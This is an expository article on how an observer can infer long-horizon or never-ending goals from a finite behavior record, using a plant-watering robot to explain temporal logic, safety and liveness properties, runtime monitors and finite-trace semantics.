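# Inferring long-horizon and never-ending goals from finite behavior

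## Goals, traces and the limits of observation

Inferring long-horizon goals from finite behavior means working out what an agent is pursuing when the record of its behavior ends too early to show it. The agent may be an animal, a person, a machine or a piece of software. Its goal may be a distant event, a condition that it restores whenever something disturbs it, or an aim with no end date. Computer scientists who check programs have a precise language for conditions on behavior that never ends, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what it takes for a system to have a goal at all. Machine-learning researchers try to recover goals from demonstrations. For AI systems the problem is practical, because they are trained and tested in episodes that may be shorter than the time their goals span.

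A robot stands beside a potted plant, and an observer records it for twelve steps. The robot waters the plant at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 and does nothing at the other steps. The observer has not seen the robot's program and cannot ask it anything. Quite a few goals fit this recording. Most people would guess that the robot is keeping the plant alive, and they may well be right, but some of the other goals lead to opposite behavior at step 15.

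### Traces, policies and the language of time

A *state* is a snapshot of everything the observer keeps track of at one step. For the robot, two entries are enough: whether the water is running and whether the soil is dry. A *trace* is a sequence of states, and a *prefix* is the finite opening part of a longer trace. In *Liveness*, a tutorial session on specifying programs, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport calls such a sequence a behavior and warns that the word covers any sequence of states, whether or not an algorithm produced it. This matters to an outside observer because someone who knows the program can sometimes prove that it will never stop, but the sequence of states alone is not enough for such a proof.

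No robot runs forever, but Lamport defends infinite traces as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of integers, which nobody can write down in full. A system that halts also has an infinite trace if we treat its last state as repeating forever. This doesn't suit the plant recording, because as far as anyone knows, the robot kept running after the recording stopped.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field in which agents learn from rewards, defines it as a function from the agent's internal state to an action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds the goal as an input, defining an agent as a map from a history and a goal to an action. An observer who infers a goal tries to invert that map using a single history. The trace does not show what the policy specifies for histories that never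 occurred, such as what the robot would do if it rained at step 8.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a language for conditions on traces. It starts from plain statements that are true or false of a single state, like "the robot is watering", and adds operators for time. Four of them are enough here:

- **X p** ("next"): p holds at the next step. At step 2 of the recording, X water is true, because the robot waters at step 3.
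- **F p** ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step. At step 4, F water is true, thanks to step 6.
- **G p** ("always"): p holds now and at every later step. If nobody ever moves the pot off the windowsill, G on-sill is true.
- **p U q** ("until"): q holds sooner or later, and p holds at every step before that. At step 4, idle U water is true: the robot idles at steps 4 and 5 and waters at step 6.

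Some authors write F as a diamond and G as a box. The operators can be combined, and their order matters. GF water means that at every point of the trace the robot still has a watering ahead of it, so it waters infinitely often. FG water means that from some step on, the robot waters at every step. A robot that waters every third step forever satisfies GF water but not FG water. With ¬ for "not", FG ¬water means that from some step on, the robot never waters. This is the negation of GF water, so every endless trace satisfies exactly one of the two.

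### Kinds of goal

An achievement goal, F p, is something an agent has to reach only once. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, builds this into a programming language for agents. An agent cannot hold as a goal anything it already believes to be true, so it drops a goal as soon as it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it has succeeded. Timing is also part of the goal. *General agents contain world models* defines a goal as a set of states to reach paired with an operator for when to reach them, either "next" or "eventually". Wet soil at the next step and wet soil eventually have the same goal states, but an agent can put off the second more or less indefinitely.

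A maintenance goal, G p, is to keep a condition true, so it does not end when the condition is reached. The standard example is a thermostat, which *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) also uses. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) imagine a robot on Mars that has to keep its fuel above a threshold, which it can do proactively or reactively. A proactive robot avoids situations in which the fuel would run low, while a reactive robot refuels only after the level has dropped below the threshold. Almost all the agent-programming platforms they discuss handled only the reactive version. Strictly speaking, a reactive robot violates G p every time the level drops below the threshold. It instead satisfies G(low → F refuel), meaning that whenever the fuel runs low, the robot eventually refuels.

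If the fuel keeps running low forever, this amounts to GF refuel, and the robot effectively has a recurrence goal of restoring the condition endlessly. The same could be true of the watering robot, if it is responding to dry soil as the other robot responds to low fuel. A recurrence goal sets no schedule. Watering at steps 3, 30, 300, 3,000 and so on satisfies GF water just as fully as watering every third step, although the growing gaps would matter to the plant.

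A goal of accumulation, such as gathering as much fruit as possible over the whole run, has no point of completion. *What is an intelligent system?* describes preferences this way. They are used to compare options and never mark a goal as met.

In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each step, and a good policy has a high expected total reward. An achievement goal can be expressed as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal state. The total is usually discounted, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching the reward sooner is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026)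 calls 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Rewards far beyond this horizon hardly count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. Many tasks are also divided into *episodes*. Each episode ends when the system enters a terminal state, and the next starts from a new initial state. A conversation with a chatbot, for example, is an episode of variable length. When the interaction could go on forever, researchers may use the average reward per step instead of the total.

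### Candidate goals for the watering robot

In the table, "on-schedule" means that the robot waters at every third step and at no other.

| Candidate goal | In symbols | After step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Water four times | F(water ∧ XF(water ∧ XF(water ∧ XF water))) | Nothing left to do |
| Water every third step until the season ends | on-schedule U season-end | Water at 15, 18 and so on, while the season lasts |
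| Water infinitely often | GF water | Water again, at no particular time |
| Harvest some day, with watering as a means | F harvest | Whatever the plant needs |
| Water for a while, then stop for good | F water ∧ FG ¬water | A last watering at some step, possibly step 12 |

All five fit the recording. Only one includes the three-step rhythm, which counts in its favor because the other four need some further fact to explain it. Such facts are easy to imagine, though. The soil may dry out in three steps, or the robot may have a timer.

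Some of the candidate goals also overlap and others conflict, which the recording does not show. A robot that waters four times and then goes idle forever meets both the goal of four waterings and the goal of stopping for good. No robot can both water infinitely often and stop for good, yet either goal is still possible at step 12. The harvest differs from the other candidates because nothing like it occurs in the recording. An observer who proposes it as the goal has seen only what may be the means to it.

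### Satisfying a condition and aiming at it

Every formula in the table is a condition on traces, and whether a given trace satisfies it is a matter of logic. But the robot can satisfy a condition without *aiming* at it, or aim at it and fail.

Suppose the robot's goal is to harvest a plant, but frost kills the plant in week three. The formula F harvest ("eventually harvest") is false of the robot's trace, even though harvesting was its goal. The philosopher Matthew Tugby makes the general point in *Teleology* that explaining something by its end does not require the end to come about. A knife, for example, can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

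*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure effort separately from success. Its score is the agent's average improvement over acting at random, divided by the largest improvement its abilities allow. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only with noise. A model that is bad at measuring will stack the wrong blocks but can still score 1. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. The method works because the experimenters assigned the goal and tested the relevant abilities separately, whereas an observer of the watering robot has done neither.

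In the opposite case, a condition comes true without anyone aiming at it. A gutter that drips onto the pot at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 leaves the same watering record as the robot. The two traditional behavioral signs of a goal can also appear without one. *Plasticity* means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence* means making up for disturbances along the way. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl shows both, since it ends up at the bottom even if it is dropped in from a different side or pushed. Bedau compares the marble with the kidneys and muscles that hold the water in a mammal's blood near 90 percent, which do seem to have a goal, and considers extra conditions that might separate the two cases. Each condition either counts a slightly more elaborate pendulum as goal-directed (one with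 a steel bob and a magnet underneath, for instance) or excludes the kidneys. The watering record is weaker evidence of a goal than the marble's behavior, because nothing disturbed the robot during the twelve steps and so nobody has seen whether it makes up for disturbances.

Failure and accident together make it hard to infer goals from behavior. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, retells a case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. From the crouching alone, the cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. It helps to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, but Scheffler noted that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it was not crouching there for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would have ignored one, because its owner would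 have brought salmon at the moment the mouse appeared. What an agent would do in other circumstances is therefore good evidence about its goal, but it is not the same thing as having the goal. The twelve-step recording doesn't show even what the agent would do in other circumstances.

Another approach sets aside the definition of aiming and measures how well a goal predicts behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number by comparing two predictions of an agent's choices, one based on the assumption that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence and the other on the assumption that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. A mouse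 that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that goes to it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19.

If the watering robot has one yes-or-no choice per step and would make the same twelve choices on every run, it scores twelve times 0.69, or about 8.3, for any goal that this schedule serves better than every other schedule does. This maximum score rules out random watering, but it is the same whether the goal is to keep the schedule for its own sake or to harvest from a plant that needs water at exactly those steps. Unless one of the twelve choices could break the pump, the goal of watering infinitely often scores zero, even if it is the robot's only goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any outcome that the agent's choices cannot affect, and these twelve choices do not affect whether the robot waters infinitely often afterwards.

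Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take a similar difficulty much further. In a maze with no cheese, every route is as good as any other, so a mouse that is wandering looks the same as one that is searching. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want to eat it now, or only to claim it now and eat it later. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that scores for it reflect only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples seem to support the weaker claim that one path through one maze fits several goals and that some goals leave no mark on some paths. Whatever model the observer prefers, a mouse that ignores cheese it would have to wait for is different from one that goes for it anyway, and an experimenter can tell which mouse is in the maze by locking the cheese away until evening. The equivalent test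 for the robot would be to end the season at step 13, or remove the plant, and keep recording.

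## What a finite record can prove or refute

An observer who cannot run such a test has only the recording, but its twelve steps still settle some questions. They prove that the robot's endless trace contains at least four waterings, which refutes the idea that the robot never waters. They don't show whether it waters infinitely often, and neither would a recording of twelve million steps. Whether a finite record can settle a condition depends on the condition's logical form, and computer scientists have worked out in some detail which forms it can settle. These results concern only the trace, not what the robot was trying to do.

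### Safety, guarantee and liveness

A *property* is a set of infinite traces, namely those that meet some condition. In 1977 Lamport drew an informal line between safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact, and later authors added the guarantee property as the mirror image of safety:

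- A property is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it.
- A property is a *guarantee property*, or co-safety property, if every trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can violate it.
- A property is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

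"The robot never waters two steps in a row" is a safety property. If the robot violates it, the violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. F harvest is a guarantee property, because after the first harvest it holds no matter what happens next. It is also a liveness property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a harvest could logically follow any prefix.

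They also point out that the good thing in a liveness property need not happen at any one moment. In GF water, for example, the good thing is an infinite collection of waterings. GF water is true of the whole trace if the robot waters at every step after a prefix, and false if it idles at every step after that prefix. Both continuations are possible after any prefix, so no prefix proves or refutes GF water. The same two continuations show that no prefix proves or refutes FG ¬water.

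The argument doesn't depend on what is in the prefix, and neither does the truth of GF water. Replacing the twelve recorded steps with twelve steps of idling, and keeping the rest of the trace, doesn't change whether GF water is true. The prefix can matter for other conditions that no finite record can settle. For example, the Mars robot's G(low → F refuel) is true of a trace in which the fuel never runs low and the robot never refuels. Adding a single step of low fuel to the start of that trace makes the condition false, because it then requires a refuelling that never happens.

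The proof assumes that both continuations are possible. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) bases an observer's verdict on what the observer knows, given all the traces the system could produce. In one example, a system runs normally for a while, then emits either an error or a harmless signal, and never emits either again. Once the harmless signal appears, an observer who knows how the system works can prove that no error will occur, but an observer who knows nothing about the system can never prove this. Similarly, someone who knew that the robot's tank held five waterings and that nobody would refill it could rule out GF water before the recording began. The results below are for an observer without such knowledge.

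### The distance between traces

Alpern and Schneider credit the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin with a geometric picture of these definitions, based on a distance between traces. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use a version in which two traces are 2⁻ⁿ apart if they agree on their first n steps and differ at the next. Traces that differ at the first step are at distance 1, while traces that share all twelve recorded steps and differ at step 13 are 1/4,096 apart. Watching the robot for longer therefore narrows down where its trace lies, but always leaves a small region around it that contains every possible continuation of the record.

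A set of traces is *open* if, for each member, all traces close enough to it are also in the set. The open sets are exactly the guarantee properties. For example, if a trace contains a harvest, every trace that agrees with it up to and including that step contains the same harvest. A set is *closed* if no sequence of its members converges to a trace outside it, and the closed sets are exactly the safety properties. F water is not closed. Suppose the robot first waters at step 10 in one trace, step 100 in the next, step 1,000 in the next, and so on. These traces all satisfy F water, but they converge to the trace in which the robot never waters, which violates it.

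A set is *dense* if every region, however small, contains at least one of its members. The dense sets of traces are the liveness properties. GF water and its opposite, FG ¬water, are both dense, so every region around the robot's trace contains some traces that satisfy GF water and others that satisfy FG ¬water. Similarly, measuring a length to any number of decimal places can never establish whether it is rational, because any margin of error contains both rational and irrational numbers.

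### Splitting a goal in two

Many conditions are neither safety nor liveness properties. One candidate goal for the robot, on-schedule U season-end, has the form "p until q". It is not a safety property, because if the season never ends and the robot keeps to its schedule forever, the condition is false even though no single step violated it. It is not a liveness property either, because a watering at step 13 with the season still running would make it permanently false. Alpern and Schneider split "p until q" into a safety condition and a liveness condition, which are easier to handle. The safety condition is that p never fails before q occurs, which here means that the robot never leaves its schedule while the season lasts. The liveness condition is that q eventually occurs, which here means that the season ends.

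Their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has a continuation in P. S is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. Both S and L contain P, and any trace in both must be in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

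For "p until q", the recipe makes S the condition "p until q, or else p forever" and L the condition "some day either q comes or p fails". This L is slightly weaker than "q comes some day", but either one combined with S gives "p until q", so the liveness part of a goal is not unique.

*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) shows how to split a property into its safety and liveness parts mechanically. It describes the property by a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace step by step and accepts the trace if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Once states that cannot lead to a marked state are removed, the machine can reject a trace either because it has no move for some step or because it keeps moving but stops visiting marked states. Marking every state leaves only the first kind of rejection,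 so the machine then recognizes the safety part. In the simplest case, where the machine never has a choice of moves, the liveness part comes from keeping the original marks and sending every missing move to a new marked state that the machine never leaves.

A goal's safety part covers what the agent must not spoil, and its liveness part covers what it still has to bring about. A finite record can refute the goal only through its safety part. But an observer should be careful about testing a goal piece by piece, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that if there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "the robot never waters" is equivalent to two statements combined: (1) from some step on, the robot idles forever, and (2) either it never waters, or from some step on it waters forever. No finite record refutes either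 statement alone, but a single watering refutes the two together.

Proof is similar. Amjad and colleagues note that no prefix can confirm either GF water or FG ¬water, even though an observer can be sure before the recording starts that one of them is true.

### The Manna–Pnueli classes

The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't separate harvesting once from watering infinitely often, because F harvest and GF water are both liveness properties. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) proposes a finer classification with six classes. In the table, p and q are conditions on the past or present that an observer can check at each step.

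| Class | Typical form | A goal of this class for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | Never flood the windowsill |
| Guarantee | F p | Harvest some day |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q | If you ever water the plant, harvest some day (G ¬water ∨ F harvest) |
| Recurrence | GF p | Water infinitely often |
| Persistence | FG p | Get the pot into the sun at some point and keep it there from then on |
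| Reactivity | GF p ∨ FG q | If the soil dries out infinitely often, water infinitely often (GF water ∨ FG ¬dry) |

An obligation or reactivity property may also join several conditions of the typical form with "and". Obligation includes all safety and guarantee properties, recurrence and persistence each include all obligations, and reactivity includes everything else in the table. Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, has a function that classifies formulas.

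A recurrence property combines infinitely many guarantee properties. GF water requires the robot to water at least once, at least twice, at least three times, and so on without end. Each of these conditions is a guarantee property, and an observer could confirm them one by one. By step 12, the first four are confirmed. Amjad and colleagues use this same list to show that an infinite collection of conditions can be impossible to settle even when each condition is easy to settle. FG ¬water is true if at least one of infinitely many alternatives holds, where the robot never waters after step 1, never waters after step 2, and so on. Each alternative is a safety property. In the geometric picture, a recurrence property is a countable intersection of open sets, and a persistence property is a countable union of closed sets.

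Manna (2009) explains in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* that two recurrence goals can always be rewritten as one. Suppose the robot waters the plant infinitely often and also turns the pot infinitely often. Then it infinitely often turns the pot after having watered the plant since the last turn. Conversely, a robot that does this infinitely often must also water the plant and turn the pot infinitely often. So if goals are only conditions on traces, even the complete infinite trace could not reveal whether an agent has two endless goals or one.

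### Monitors with three answers

*Runtime verification* means checking a system while it runs. A program called a *monitor* reads the trace as it grows and reports whether some condition is true or false. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) argues that a monitor needs a third answer, because with only two it must give one of them even when the evidence is still open. In the paper's logic, LTL3, the answer is "true" if every infinite continuation of the prefix (the trace so far) satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A prefix that yields "true" is a *good prefix* and one that yields "false" is a *bad prefix*. An *ugly prefix* is inconclusive, and so is every finite extension of it, so there is no point in running the monitor any longer.

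Under this definition, we can't compute the answer for an "or" statement from the answers for its parts. Before the recording starts, "the robot waters some day" and "the robot idles some day" are both inconclusive, but "it waters some day or idles some day" is already true, since the robot has to do one of the two at the first step. "It waters some day or harvests some day" also joins two inconclusive statements, but it is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the meaning of a formula in LTL3 can't be built up from its parts. Amjad and colleagues found a way to do it by giving each formula a set of traces instead of a single answer.

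The set contains the formula's *definitive prefixes*, the traces after which the formula must be true. A finite trace is definitive exactly when it is a good prefix. Amjad and colleagues prove that a property and its set of definitive prefixes determine each other, so LTL3 is ordinary LTL presented differently. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. On this view, the robot's goal is still a condition on its whole endless trace, however early the observer stops watching, whereas LTLf treats the finite trace as the complete behavior.

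In a technique called *formula progression*, the observer replaces a formula after each step with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. "Water four times" becomes "water three times" after step 3, "water twice" after step 6 and "water once" after step 9. After step 12 nothing is left to satisfy, so the formula is true. GF water, once simplified, is still GF water after every step, whatever the robot did, so the observer gets no closer to proving or refuting it.

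Many prefixes are neither good, bad nor ugly, because they are undecided now but could still be decided later. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) completes the classification by dividing these prefixes into three types. A prefix is *positive* if the formula can still come out true but never false, *negative* if it can still come out false but never true, and *neutral* if both verdicts are possible. These terms let us describe the exact status of each of the five candidate goals at the end of the recording.

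| Candidate goal | Class | Status after step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Water four times | Guarantee | Good: the watering at step 12 proved it |
| Water every third step until the season ends | Guarantee | Neutral: the end of the season would prove it, and a step off schedule would refute it |
| Water infinitely often | Recurrence | Ugly |
| Harvest some day | Guarantee | Positive: a harvest would prove it, and nothing can refute it |
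| Water for a while, then stop for good | Persistence | Ugly |

The recording has not refuted any of the five goals, because only goals that fit it were listed. Further watching could prove two more of them but could refute only one, the goal with the three-step rhythm. "Never water two steps in a row", which also fits the recording, is negative at step 12 because the robot could still break it, but no finite record could show that it never will.

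### Which goals are monitorable?

Definitions of *monitorable* are meant to tell people in advance whether a monitor for a given condition is worth running, but several of them are incompatible. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) recounts that Pnueli and Zaks were the first to formalize the idea, for a formula together with the part of the trace already seen. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined it for the formula alone, which is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict is possible whatever has happened so far. *Weak* monitorability is much easier to achieve, because it requires only one prefix that gives a verdict. *Strong* monitorability requires every trace to yield a verdict after finitely many steps. Amjad and colleagues prove that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. "Harvest within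 200 steps" is one because it has a deadline.

The condition that the robot waters at step 2 or waters infinitely often is weakly monitorable, because watering at step 2 would have proved it. But the robot idled at step 2, so the condition could then hold only if the robot watered infinitely often (GF water), and the prefix was ugly from then on. GF water is not monitorable in any of these senses, because every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly for it.

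Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart gave a counterexample to the common belief that monitoring works only for safety properties. Translated to the robot, it is the condition that the robot either does nothing except idle and water until it eventually harvests, or idles forever. After any undecided prefix, a harvest would settle the condition as true and a forbidden act, such as digging up the plant, would settle it as false. The condition is therefore monitorable, even though it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. It is true if the robot idles forever and false if the robot waters forever, but in both cases the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step. With a safety property, an endless run of "inconclusive" would at least mean that the property holds. That inference fails here, so a long period without a violation is weaker evidence than it would be for a safety property.

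Conditions that a monitor can never decide are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the 97 usable LTL formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns, which other researchers had gathered from real software projects. For 43 of the formulas, the monitor shrank to a single state that outputs "inconclusive" forever. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) still cites that figure, though a later page of the paper by Bauer and colleagues gives 44. Chen and colleagues reran the collection with their own tool and found 42, tracing the difference to one formula that Bauer's team had misjudged when inspecting the monitors by hand. By any of these counts, more than two fifths of the formulas cannot be settled by any finite record.

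In the recount, a finite record could refute but never prove 40 of the 55 monitorable formulas, and could prove but never refute 6. Both verdicts were possible for the other 9. Software specifications contain many prohibitions, so the proportions might be quite different for agents' goals. Still, an observer usually can't assume that enough data will produce a yes or a no.

Engineers tend to discard conditions that are not monitorable. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, propose keeping them and monitoring what can be monitored. Every property has a smallest safety property containing it, which has the same bad prefixes, and a largest guarantee property inside it, which has the same good prefixes. Running monitors for both yields every verdict a finite record can support, and also shows when no verdict can be reached any more. One of their examples,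 adapted to the robot, is the condition "start in the greenhouse and harvest some day, or start on the windowsill and water infinitely often". If the first state shows a greenhouse, the monitor waits for a harvest. If it shows a windowsill, the monitor can stop at once. The method can never give a verdict on GF water alone, because the smallest safety property containing it contains all traces and the largest guarantee property inside it is empty.

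### Observers who may change their minds

So far every verdict has been final. A monitor that outputs "true" never takes it back, which is why it so often stays inconclusive. Scientists generally use a looser standard, keeping a theory while it fits and dropping it when it doesn't. Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly did much to develop, studies what an observer can achieve by this standard. The observer follows a fixed rule that answers "yes" or "no" after every step, and later answers may contradict earlier ones. The answers *settle* on "yes" if they are all "yes" from some step on.

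A rule *verifies* a property in the limit if its answers settle on "yes" for exactly the traces that satisfy the property. When a trace violates the property, the answers may settle on "no" or switch back and forth forever. A rule *refutes* a property in the limit if its answers settle on "no" for exactly the traces that violate it. A rule *decides* a property in the limit if its answers settle on the correct one for every trace. Under these definitions, the observer need not know when the answers have settled, so the answer at step 12 may be final or may change at step 13.

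Safety and guarantee properties are easy to decide in the limit. The observer answers "yes" for a safety property until the bad thing happens, or "no" for a guarantee property until the good thing happens, and then switches permanently. Obligations can take a few more switches. For "if you ever water the plant, harvest some day", the observer answers "yes" at steps 1 and 2, switches to "no" when the robot waters at step 3, and switches back if the robot ever harvests, so the answer changes at most twice.

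A simple rule for GF water is to answer "yes" if the robot watered at this step and "no" if it didn't. On the recording, the rule answers "yes" four times and "no" eight times. It answers "yes" infinitely often exactly when GF water holds, because if the robot stops for good, every answer after the last watering is "no". The rule therefore refutes GF water in the limit. With "yes" and "no" exchanged, it verifies FG ¬water in the limit. But when GF water holds, the original rule's answers may never settle. If the robot waters every third step forever, two out of every three answers are wrong.

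A rule that answers "yes" as long as the last watering was less than 100 steps ago handles the robot with the three-step rhythm, but no rule handles every trace. Suppose an adversary controls the robot and knows the rule. The adversary lets the robot idle until the rule answers "no". This must happen eventually if the rule is to settle on the right answer for a robot that idles forever, since GF water is false in that case. The adversary then has the robot water once and idle until the next "no", and repeats this forever. The resulting trace has infinitely many waterings, so GF water is true, yet the rule answers "no" infinitely often and never settles on "yes". Against the 100-step rule, the adversary has the robot water about once every hundred steps. If a rule allows longer and longer gaps, the adversary makes the gaps longer too, which GF water permits because it sets no schedule.

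The argument shows that GF water is not verifiable in the limit. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives a general theorem that covers the other classes. In a space with a distance, like the space of traces, the properties verifiable in the limit are exactly the countable unions of closed sets. Persistence properties have this form, but recurrence properties do not unless they are also persistence properties. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) shows that a property is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its negation are verifiable in the limit. GF water is not decidable in the limit because only its negation is verifiable in the limit.

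Some reactivity properties can be neither verified nor refuted. One example is the goal of watering infinitely often if the soil dries out infinitely often. On traces where the soil is dry at every step, the goal reduces to GF water, which no rule verifies. On traces where the robot never waters, it reduces to FG ¬dry, which no rule refutes, because refuting it would mean verifying that the soil dries out infinitely often. So even an observer with unlimited time who can revise freely has no rule that settles on "yes" exactly when the goal is met, or one that settles on "no" exactly when it isn't.

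An observer can follow a rule that settles on "it has stopped for good" exactly when that is true, but no rule does the same for "it will never stop". The adversary can defeat any rule for the second claim only because it can make the gaps between waterings as long as it likes. If the observer knew that the robot would never pause for more than 100 steps unless it had stopped for good, the 101st idle step in a row would prove that it had stopped, and answering "yes" until then and "no" afterwards would decide GF water. Fischer makes the weaker assumption that the trace comes from a random process with finitely many states, and gets the weaker result that the traces that defeat the monitor have probability zero.

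## Reading a cut-off record as a finished one

GF water is hard to settle because its truth depends on steps that nobody has recorded. If we treat the twelve recorded steps as the robot's whole trace, every formula is either true or false. Linear temporal logic read this way is called LTLf, with the f for "finite". Some formulas change meaning a great deal under this reading. Researchers in automated planning and business software had been using temporal formulas on finite traces for years when De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) pointed out, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, that hardly anyone had discussed these changes.

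### What the formulas mean on a finite trace

In ordinary LTL every step has a next one. A finite trace has a last step, where "next" can have two meanings:

- **X p** ("strong next"): there is a next step, and p holds there.
- **N p** ("weak next"): if there is a next step, p holds there.

If step 12 is the last step, then X water and X idle are both false there, while N water and N idle are both true. The choice between X and N therefore affects even simple rules. "After every watering, idle at the next step" is true of the recording with N but false with X, because nothing follows the watering at step 12. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, warn that the wrong choice can make a formula trivial. FN harvest is true of every finite trace and GX harvest is false of every finite trace, because at the last step N harvest is always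 true and X harvest is always false.

The other operators keep their meanings but cover only the steps through the last one. F p requires p to hold at or before the last step, p U q requires the same of q, and G p requires p to hold at every step from the current one through the last. The formula *last*, short for ¬X true, holds only at the last step, so it never holds on an infinite trace.

### How recurrence and persistence collapse

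On a finite trace, GF p means only that p holds at the last step. GF p says that at every step, p holds then or later. Nothing comes after the last step, so p has to hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, then at every step p holds then or later, and GF p is true.

FG p means that p holds at every step from some step on, including the last. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, FG p is true because we can choose that step as the starting point. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that GF p and FG p are both equivalent to F(last ∧ p), and that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly inside each other is never meaningful in LTLf.

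If the recording of the robot stops at step 12, right after a watering, GF water ("waters infinitely often") is true. So is FG water ("eventually waters at every step"), although the robot idled for eight of the twelve steps. If the recording stops at step 11 instead, GF water is false and FG ¬water ("stops for good") is true, even though the robot is the same.

GF water is true at four of the twelve possible stopping points and false at the other eight. It is true exactly when the robot has just watered, so its value at a single stopping point is almost no evidence about endless watering. Only the whole endless series of values would be conclusive.

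Some formulas that combine the two operators keep more of their meaning because another connective separates them. The Mars robot's G(low → F refuel) means on a finite trace that whenever the fuel runs low, the robot refuels before the end. This is a sensible requirement for a finished mission, but for one still under way, the formula is false whenever the recording stops after the fuel runs low and before the robot refuels.

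De Giacomo and Vardi also propose a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf. For example, LDLf can express that a trace has an even number of steps, which LTLf cannot. The standard reasoning problems stay in the same complexity class. But LDLf is also interpreted over finite traces, so it can't express recurrence either.

### Weak, neutral and strong views

Chip designers met the problem early, because they test designs by simulating them for a limited time. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, distinguish a *maximal* path, whose last state has no successor, from a *truncated* one, which may simply have been cut short. If a truncated path leaves a requirement unmet, this may be the fault of the test. They define three ways to evaluate a formula when the path stops before the question is settled:

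- In the *weak* view, the formula counts as true when in doubt. F harvest holds on every finite record, and G p holds unless the record contains a violation.
- In the *strong* view, it counts as false when in doubt. F harvest holds only after a harvest, and G p never holds on a finite record.
- The *neutral* view is LTLf. F harvest needs a harvest in the record, and G p needs a record without violations.

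The definitions treat whatever follows the cut as an empty trace, which satisfies every formula weakly and no formula strongly. Negation swaps the two views, so ¬p holds weakly exactly when p does not hold strongly. A formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly.

This removes the dependence on the last step for GF water, which holds weakly but not strongly wherever the recording stops. But the same is true of FG ¬water, so the verdicts no longer give any information about either formula. Even GF water ∧ FG ¬water, which no infinite trace satisfies, holds weakly on every finite record. An LTL3 monitor would reject it before the first step. Eisner and colleagues accept such oddities partly because a semantics that requires some real continuation to satisfy the formula, though it would detect the contradiction, can need far more memory to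 check formulas.

*Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extends the approach to records that are incomplete in other ways, including ones broken into segments.

### Provisional verdicts

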